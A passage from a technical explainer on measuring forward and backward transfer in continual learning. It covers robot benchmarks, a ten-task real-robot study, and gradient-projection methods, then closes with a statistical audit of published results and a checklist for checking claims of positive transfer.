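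The solution is to add each general test to the matrix as an extra column and subtract the model's score before the sequence from its later scores. Suppose the invented model solved 40% of a set of maths problems at the start and 38%, 25%, 24% and 22% after each of the four tasks. Its ACC and BWT would stay at 0.8075 and −0.017, but the new column would show a loss of 18 points, most of it during task 2. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) follows this design and tests the model on all of MMLU after each of 15 tasks. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) computes BWT on the sequence alone, to keep it comparable with other work, and reports coding ability separately.

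Small general tests give noisy scores. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) uses HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. For a model that solves half of each, the standard errors are about 3.9 and 1.4 percentage points. Testing the model on the same problems before and after training makes the difference less noisy, because each problem's difficulty stays the same. Even so, adding general tests can reveal losses only in the abilities they cover.

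### Robot benchmarks

Robot studies usually measure the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. *LIBERO* (2023), a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, has three measures based on this success rate:

- **Forward transfer** is the average success rate at regular checkpoints while the robot trains on the new task.
- **Negative backward transfer** is the success rate just after learning a task minus the average success rate on it after each later task.
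- **Area under the success curve** averages a task's forward transfer score with its success rates after all later tasks, so it combines learning and retention.

For the invented matrix, the negative backward transfer is 0.04 for task 1, −0.005 for task 2 and 0.02 for task 3, which averages 0.018. If the average success rate while training on task 3 were 0.80, the area for that task would be (0.80 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.83.

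LIBERO's forward transfer score, unlike Continual World's, does not subtract a reference, so it can rank only methods that start from the same model. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that plain sequential training can beat methods designed for lifelong learning on this score despite retaining less. *CRL-VLA* (2026) uses tasks from LIBERO but defines forward transfer as the success rate on a task before training on it, minus a baseline, so its scores are not comparable with LIBERO's even on the same tasks.

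*CRL-VLA* studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers pre-train them on large collections of robot recordings. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that they forget little, but its evidence comes from simulation. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, argue that such results may overstate retention. Pre-training data often include the benchmark tasks, so the model may already have had the skills before the sequence began. Some studies also scale the robot's movements using statistics from the whole sequence, including tasks the model has not yet been trained on.

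Forgetting in simulation also depends on how the data arrive. When Yan and colleagues trained such a model on an online stream without clear task boundaries, the best existing method that stored no data ended with success rates of about 20% to 45% across four sets of manipulation tasks. Their own method, which routes each input to specialized modules, reached 79% to 95%.

### Ten tasks on a real robot

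Zhu and colleagues taught a pair of robot arms ten tasks, five with one arm and five with both. They fine-tuned π0.5, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from the company Physical Intelligence, on 500 demonstrations of each one-arm task and 300 of each two-arm task. An attempt earns a point for each step it completes, and the total is converted to a score from 0 to 100. Folding a towel, for example, has five steps, from finding the right corner to aligning the edges. An attempt loses points for some errors, such as knocking over a bowl.

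They measured forward transfer after training, using π0.5 fine-tuned on one task for 4,000 steps as the reference. They ran the one-arm and two-arm tasks as separate five-task sequences.

| Sequence and method | Final average | BWT | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm, single-task models | 86.9 | – | – |
| One arm, joint training | 82.6 | – | – |
| One arm, plain sequential training | 31.4 | −81.0 | +11.6 |
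| One arm, replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | +11.4 |
| Two arms, single-task models | 88.0 | – | – |
| Two arms, joint training | 83.2 | – | – |
| Two arms, plain sequential training | 38.3 | −68.6 | +6.4 |
| Two arms, replay | 97.2 | +1.9 | +9.6 |

Forgetting in plain sequential training is far too large to be noise. After learning five one-arm tasks, the robot scored 0 at hanging a cup and 20 at stacking bowls, the first task it learned.

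The evidence for forward transfer on the one-arm tasks is weaker, because almost all of the gain comes from folding the towel. The single-task models scored 97.5 on hanging the cup and 100 on pressing a button, which left almost no room for improvement. On the last task, pushing a box, plain sequential training scored 85, the same as the single-task model. The average gain of 11.6 over four tasks is 46.4 points in total, so at least 43.9 must come from the towel, where the single-task model scored only 52. The earlier tasks may well have helped, since the arm and cameras were the same. But the joint model scored 92 on the towel, so the single-task model may simply have needed more than 4,000 steps, or that run may have gone badly. All the runs used a single random seed.

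The same caution applies to the claim that replay beats joint training with the same number of updates. On the one-arm tasks the gap is 14.6 points, but 13.3 of them come from the button-pressing task, where the joint model scored 33.3. Replay beat joint training on all five two-arm tasks, which is better evidence for the claim.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the share of training batches that replayed old demonstrations. BWT was −21.1 at 5% replay, +1.5 at 20% and +8.7 at 50%. They chose 20% over 50% despite its lower BWT, because 50% replay kept the robot from learning new tasks well.

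A change in how movements are scaled can also look like forgetting. The model outputs numbers that software converts into movements using statistics from the training data. If those statistics change with each task, the same output moves the arm differently. Keeping the first task's statistics throughout worked best of the three options tested. With this scaling and a higher share of replay, weighted towards the two-arm tasks, the robot learned all ten tasks in one alternating sequence, with an average forward transfer of +8.7 and BWT of −2.7.

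### How many trials a small transfer needs

Transfers of two or three percentage points are hard to detect on a robot because slow trials limit the sample size. If the true success rate is p and the robot makes n independent attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8 and 30 attempts, this is 7.3 points. A transfer score compares two such rates, so its standard error is about 10.3 points and its 95% margin of error is about 20 points, too large to distinguish a real five-point gain on one task from noise.

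Averaging over nine earlier tasks reduces the margin on BWT to about seven points, which is still larger than the −2.7 that Zhu and colleagues found in their ten-task sequence. To get a margin of five points on a single task, the robot would need about 490 attempts for each of the two rates. At two minutes an attempt, that is more than 16 hours for one entry of the matrix. Extra attempts are easy to run in a simulator, but reducing the uncertainty caused by variation between training runs requires more seeds.

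Scoring each step can reduce the noise without making a gain easier to detect. Suppose every failed attempt at a five-step task fails at the last step and scores 80 instead of 0. The scores then vary a fifth as much as pass-or-fail results, but a five-point rise in the success rate raises the average score by only one point, so the gain is just as hard to detect. Step scores help when earlier learning changes how far failed attempts get, for example when a robot that used to miss the towel now grasps it but folds it badly.

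## Checking a claim of positive transfer

A paper that claims positive transfer usually reports final average accuracy, a forward score and a backward score. These numbers constrain each other, so a reader who also has the single-task accuracies can check them for consistency with simple arithmetic.

### How the scores add up

Compared with learning task i alone, learning it as part of a sequence changes its final accuracy by R[T,i] − S[i], where S[i] is the single-task reference. Adding and subtracting the accuracy just after training splits this change in two:

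R[T,i] − S[i] = (R[i,i] − S[i]) + (R[T,i] − R[i,i])

R[i,i] − S[i] is the effect of earlier tasks on task i, and R[T,i] − R[i,i] is the effect of later ones. Averaged over all T tasks, the left side becomes ACC minus the mean single-task reference. On the right, the effects of later tasks add up to (T − 1) × BWT, because no task follows the last one. The effects of earlier tasks add up to (T − 1) × the after-training forward transfer, plus whatever difference there is on task 1. Therefore

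ACC − mean of S = (T − 1)/T × (after-training forward transfer + BWT) + (R[1,1] − S[1])/T

In the invented matrix, ACC is 0.8075 and the single-task references average 0.8125, so the left side is −0.005. The right side is also 3/4 × (0.010 − 0.0167) = −0.005, since the task 1 term is zero when task 1 matches its reference. The identity also holds for averages over several runs, so it applies to published tables. For the language models that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained, the sum had no separate task 1 term because their forward score already included that task.

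The left side, the net gain over separate networks, doesn't depend on the diagonal of the matrix, which holds the network's accuracy on each task just after learning it. Those accuracies affect only how the net gain divides into forward and backward transfer. A second learner that ended the four invented tasks with the same accuracies, but had learned tasks 2 and 3 less well at first, would have the same net gain, with less forward transfer and more backward transfer.

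| | Just after learning tasks 1 to 4 | Final accuracies | Forward transfer | BWT | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.80, 0.78, 0.88, 0.82 | 0.74, 0.81, 0.86, 0.82 | +0.010 | −0.017 | 0.8075 |
| Weaker start | 0.80, 0.72, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.74, 0.81, 0.86, 0.82 | −0.030 | +0.023 | 0.8075 |

The second learner's backward transfer is positive instead of negative, although it ends no better on any task and was worse on two tasks earlier in training. A paper that reported only ACC and BWT would rank it higher. A method can also raise its forward score while lowering its backward score, by fitting each new task more closely and then forgetting more of it.

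This complicates Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's advice to prefer, among models with similar ACC, the one with more backward and forward transfer. If forward transfer means the after-training score, then of two models with equal ACC, the one with more backward transfer has less forward transfer, apart from any difference on task 1. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the zero-shot score for forward transfer. The identity doesn't contain that score, so it doesn't show whether a high BWT came from weak initial learning.

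### How methods try to produce transfer

Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new task and g_old the gradient on an old one. A small training step of size α on the new task changes the old task's loss by about −α⟨g_old, g_new⟩, where the inner product ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Training on the new task therefore improves the old one when the inner product is positive and makes it worse when the inner product is negative.

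GEM accepts an update unchanged only if its inner product with the gradient on each old task's stored examples is at least zero. Otherwise, it corrects the update by adding a weighted sum of those gradients. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found that adding a small constant to the weights favoured backward gains. In effect, this trains the network a little more on the stored examples, so some of GEM's backward transfer probably comes from replay.

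Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), a 2021 method, stores the main directions of the old tasks' inputs to each layer rather than examples. A layer's gradient always lies in the span of its inputs, so GPM removes from each update the part that lies along the stored directions. The old tasks' outputs then hardly change.

Gradient projection removes the part of each update that lies along the input directions of old tasks, which can stop a network from learning a related task. *TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which task 2 has the same labels as task 1 and the same inputs with every sign flipped. The inputs span the same directions, so the projection removes the entire update and the network learns nothing, although reversing the sign of the weights would solve the task. In each layer, TRGP (trust region gradient projection) finds the old tasks whose input directions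 contain a large part of the new gradient, then learns a matrix that rescales the old weights along those directions for the new task only. In the example, scaling by −1 would be enough. The old weights stay frozen, so the method is designed for forward transfer.

The same group added a way to get backward transfer in CUBER, described in *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2022). CUBER stores each old task's gradient from the end of its training. If the new gradient lies largely along an old task's input directions and agrees with the stored gradient, CUBER lets the new task change the old weights, with a penalty on large changes. It stops as soon as the two gradients disagree. Thorough training on the old task limits the possible improvement, because the old gradient is then close to zero and hardly any step lowers the old loss much. A gain on test images would have to come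 from information that the old training data lacked.

Other methods first decide which tasks are similar. *Continual Learning of a Mixed Sequence of Similar and Dissimilar Tasks* (Ke, Liu and Huang, 2021) introduces CAT, which trains a one-layer classifier for the new task on the frozen features of each old task. If the classifier does better on validation images than a network trained from scratch, CAT treats the old task as similar. It blocks changes to the units that dissimilar tasks use, leaves the units of similar tasks trainable, and learns how much weight to give each similar task's features. The from-scratch network is half the size of the network it is compared with, which makes it easier for an old task to count as similar.

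ETCL (Enhanced Task Continual Learning), the 2026 method of Wang, Wu and colleagues, gives each task a mask that selects between 20% and 50% of the weights in every layer. It freezes the weights a task has used, but later tasks can reuse them. ETCL counts two tasks as similar if their features lie closer together in the trained network than in an untrained copy, by more than a threshold set for each dataset. For a new task with similar predecessors, it aligns the first gradient used to choose the mask with that of the most similar old task. It also updates the output-layer weights of the similar old tasks. Since the old tasks' features stay frozen, any backward gain has to come from better output-layer weights.

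### What CUBER and CAT gained

On Split CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, CUBER's BWT was +0.13 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.08 over five runs. On a 20-task sequence of ImageNet photographs, it was +0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.15. TRGP's BWT on the two benchmarks was −0.9 and −0.5, respectively. Lin and colleagues present CUBER as the first method to show positive backward transfer on these benchmarks with a fixed-size network and no replay. The variation between runs is small enough to support the positive sign.

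The gain of 0.13 points is small, equal to about 12 of the 9,000 test images in the nine earlier CIFAR-100 tasks. In a separate test of how strictly the gradients must agree, the same setting has the same accuracy but a BWT of +0.22. The strictest setting in that test cut BWT to 0.01 but left final accuracy almost unchanged, at 75.55% compared with 75.54%. CUBER's forward scores (+2.8 points on Split CIFAR-100) are relative to GPM, so they compare the two methods but don't show whether earlier tasks helped either of them.

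CAT's gains are larger. The table gives average accuracy on the similar tasks only, in sequences that mixed 10 similar tasks with 10 or 20 dissimilar ones.

| Similar tasks | Mixed with | Separate networks | CAT, just learned | CAT, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-EMNIST (handwriting) | 10 EMNIST tasks | 52.4% | 61.0% | 61.3% |
| F-EMNIST | 20 EMNIST tasks | 53.1% | 60.8% | 61.9% |
| F-CelebA (smiling or not) | 10 CIFAR-100 tasks | 60.7% | 68.7% | 69.1% |
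| F-CelebA | 20 CIFAR-100 tasks | 62.7% | 67.8% | 71.6% |

Forward transfer is between 5 and 9 points in every row. Ke and colleagues also say that backward transfer markedly improves the F-CelebA results, but the ten F-CelebA tasks have only 110 test images in total. Testing on the same images in each of five task orders gives 550 predictions. The gain from 68.7% to 69.1% is therefore two more correct predictions, and the gain from 67.8% to 71.6% is 21 more.

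Averaging over tasks gives an F-CelebA task with about 11 test images the same weight as a CIFAR-100 task with 1,000. On a mix of F-CelebA tasks and 10 CIFAR-100 tasks, CAT beat separate networks by 2.3 points overall, gaining 8.4 points on the F-CelebA tasks and losing 3.8 on the CIFAR-100 tasks.

Some of the transfer needed no special method. When Ke and colleagues used a convolutional network on the longer CIFAR-100 mix, average accuracy on the smiling tasks was 65.5% for separate networks, 74.6% for plain sequential training and 77.3% for CAT. On the shorter mix, plain training gained nothing over separate networks, while CAT gained about 9 points. Comparing CAT only with separate networks would attribute the whole gain to CAT in both cases.

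### Auditing the ETCL results

Wang and colleagues report the strongest results of this group. They tested ETCL on four sequences of only similar tasks. The table gives accuracies in percent and differences in percentage points. The last column is the right side of the identity without the term for task 1.

| Sequence | Separate networks | ETCL | Net gain | Forward transfer | BWT | (T − 1)/T × (forward + BWT) |
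|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-EMNIST, 10 tasks | 69.85 | 80.32 | 10.47 | 9.48 | 1.41 | 9.80 |
| F-EMNIST, 35 tasks | 71.55 | 82.57 | 11.02 | 10.55 | 0.80 | 11.03 |
| F-CelebA, 10 tasks | 75.55 | 87.27 | 11.72 | 12.02 | 1.07 | 11.78 |
| F-CelebA, 20 tasks | 76.09 | 86.82 | 10.73 | 10.33 | 0.96 | 10.73 |

On the 20-task F-CelebA sequence, the net gain is 0.1073, and 19/20 × (0.1033 + 0.0096) is also 0.1073. In two other rows, the two figures agree to within a tenth of a point. On the ten-task F-EMNIST sequence, however, the net gain is 0.67 points higher than the formula gives. Because the net gain is an average over ten tasks, this implies that ETCL beat the reference by 6.7 points on task 1, where no earlier task could have helped. Either the reference network was weaker for reasons unrelated to transfer or one of the published figures is wrong. If the reference was weaker by that much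 on every task, this would account for most of the forward score in that row.

The forward scores of the seven competing methods don't seem to come from the same formula as ETCL's. For all seven methods on both F-CelebA sequences, the net gain equals forward transfer plus BWT exactly, without the factor (T − 1)/T that appears in ETCL's rows. It looks as if their forward scores were calculated by subtracting BWT from the net gain. On the ten-task sequence, ETCL's reported forward transfer is 4.6 points higher than GPM's. Using the printed formula for both, and assuming each matched its reference on task 1, the lead is about 3.6 points.

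The same arithmetic shows that all the methods were compared with the same single-task accuracies, even though their architectures differed. ETCL and most others used a ResNet-18, CAT used a small fully connected network, and another method used an AlexNet. CAT's forward transfer on the ten-task F-EMNIST sequence is −10.4 points in this table. Ke and colleagues compared CAT with separate networks of the same type and found +8.7 points on F-EMNIST tasks. The sequences also differed, but a score that compares a small network with a ResNet-18 can't show whether earlier tasks helped.

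GPM, which only protects old tasks and has no mechanism for transfer, averaged 5.2 points of forward transfer over the four sequences, about half of ETCL's 10.6. TRGP and CUBER, which build on GPM to add transfer, averaged only 2.3 and 2.5. The table omits plain sequential training, which would be the natural next comparison.

An ablation makes it doubtful that the parts of ETCL work as described. Wang and colleagues introduce a step that updates the output layer to get backward transfer. Without this step, final accuracy fell by 9 to 12.5 points and ended within two points of the accuracy of separate networks. But BWT with the step was at most 1.4 points, so by the identity, the step must mainly either raise accuracy on each new task or prevent forgetting. Its loss includes a term that pulls the new task's output weights towards those of similar tasks, which could well help the new task.

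The F-CelebA sequences also aren't task-incremental, because all their tasks share one output layer and the network gets no task label at test time. Each later celebrity therefore adds training data for the same smile detector, so a small gain on earlier celebrities is unsurprising.

On sequences that mix similar and dissimilar tasks, the transfer scores are smaller. With two kinds of network and two mixes, forward transfer was between 0.7 and 1.5 points and BWT between 0.1 and 2.5. If the ten F-CelebA tasks had kept their 12-point forward gain and the CIFAR-100 tasks had gained nothing, the average over both would be about 6 points, but it was about 1.5. The similar tasks may have gained less because the networks were different, or the dissimilar tasks may have lost. The published averages combine the two groups, so we can't tell from them which happened.

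Wang and colleagues also report some forward transfer on sequences of dissimilar tasks, where ETCL beat separate networks by 0.4 points on permuted digits and 4.75 on the ImageNet photographs. But their accuracies for separate networks on these two sequences (96.70% and 69.46%) and on Split CIFAR-100 (79.58%) are identical to the ones Lin and colleagues list for joint training in the CUBER paper. If these are really joint-training results, the first two comparisons don't measure forward transfer.

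### How large a gain has to be

Suppose each task has 1,000 test images and accuracy is about 80%. The formula applied earlier to robot trials gives a standard error of 0.0126 for one measured accuracy and 0.018 for the difference between two independent ones. In a ten-task sequence, nine tasks contribute to the score. Averaging over them divides the standard error of the difference by 3, to 0.006, so the 95% margin is about ±0.012.

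With test sets of this size, a forward gain of 0.09 or more is at least 15 standard errors from zero, so random variation in the test images can't explain it. A backward gain of 0.01 is within the margin of sampling error.

This calculation is too pessimistic for backward transfer, because the network takes the same test twice. Images that it gets right both times, or wrong both times, add no noise to the difference. Let a be the share of images that change from wrong to right and b the share that change from right to wrong. For n test images, the standard error of the change is

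√((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

If 5% of the test images change from wrong to right and 4% change from right to wrong, the gain in accuracy is 0.01. The standard error is 0.0095 on one task and 0.0032 for the average over nine tasks, so an average gain of 0.01 is about three standard errors. If the changes are 10% and 9% instead, the same gain is about two standard errors. An experimenter can calculate the standard error by saving the prediction for every test image at each stage, which takes very little storage.

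Neither calculation covers differences between training runs. The CIFAR-100 matrix that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato published for GEM shows how much accuracy can change within one run. Accuracy on the first task, measured on the same 500 images, fell from 63.2% after the fourth task to 51.6% after the fifth. The run's BWT was +0.0042, which is smaller than the unpaired standard error of about 0.007 for 19 earlier tasks with 500 images each. The score is therefore no evidence of a gain, even before accounting for these changes.

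Repeating the experiment helps show whether a gain is larger than the variation between runs. With five runs, the 95% margin on the average score is about 1.24 times the standard deviation between runs, so a gain of 0.01 exceeds this margin only if that standard deviation is below about 0.008. The runs also have to vary both the initial weights and the order of the classes. Buzzega and colleagues averaged ten runs with different initial weights but introduced the classes in the same order every time, so the spread between their runs leaves out the effect of order. Ke and colleagues used five random orders.

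For the similar and mixed sequences, Wang and colleagues give standard deviations for final accuracy but not for the transfer scores. ETCL's BWT was above zero in all eight experiments with similar tasks, four on similar sequences and four on mixed ones, which is some evidence of backward transfer. If the scores were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of zero, all eight would be positive once in 256 times. However, they are not independent, because the same ten F-EMNIST tasks are in three of the experiments and the same ten F-CelebA tasks are in another three.

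On the ten-task F-EMNIST sequence, GPM and TRGP, which are designed to keep old outputs unchanged and not to improve old tasks, had BWTs of 2.2 and 3.0 points, compared with ETCL's 1.4. CAT had the second-highest BWT (2.6 points) but the lowest final accuracy of all the methods. A one-point backward gain on these sequences is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism for backward transfer works, even if the gain is real.

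The F-CelebA gains may be even smaller in absolute terms. Wang and colleagues don't give the test set sizes. If each task has 11 test images, as in CAT's experiments, the gain of 1.07 points on the ten-task sequence is about one image out of 99. Even then, the forward gain would be a little over two standard errors. The test sets may be larger, though, because one image out of 110 would move the average by 0.9 points, and the reported standard deviation of final accuracy is only 0.11.

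### A checklist

The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The first six need only the paper and a calculator.

1. **Find the formula and the reference.** A forward score that subtracts the untrained reference has an expected value of zero when each task has its own new head. A score that subtracts nothing, or subtracts another method's score, can't show that transfer was positive.

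2. **Compute the net gain, ACC minus the mean single-task accuracy.** If it is zero or negative, separate networks would have done at least as well, whatever the transfer columns contain. Separate networks may still need more memory.

3. **Put the published scores into the identity.** Multiply anything left over by T to get the implied difference on task 1. More than a point or two suggests an unfair reference or an error in the table.

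4. **Check that the reference matches the method** in architecture, training time and tuning effort. One reference row for several architectures is a warning sign.

5. **Look at accuracy just after learning.** A positive BWT means little if the network learned its tasks much less well than a single-task network.

6. **Convert the gain into test images.** Multiply it by the number of test images in the tasks that contribute to the score. A gain of three images needs no further discussion.

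7. **Ask for the changes task by task**, or at least for similar and dissimilar tasks separately.

8. **Compare with simpler methods.** Plain sequential training shows how much transfer the tasks produce by themselves, and a method that only protects old tasks shows how much comes from protection. The new mechanism deserves credit only for the rest.

9. **Replace the task that supposedly helped** with an unrelated one, as in the control for replay. If the gain stays, it came from extra training or replay.

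10. **Repeat the whole experiment** with several seeds and several task orders, with settings chosen without the test data, and report the spread of the transfer scores themselves. For a claimed backward gain of one point, five runs are enough only if the score varies by less than about 0.8 points between them.
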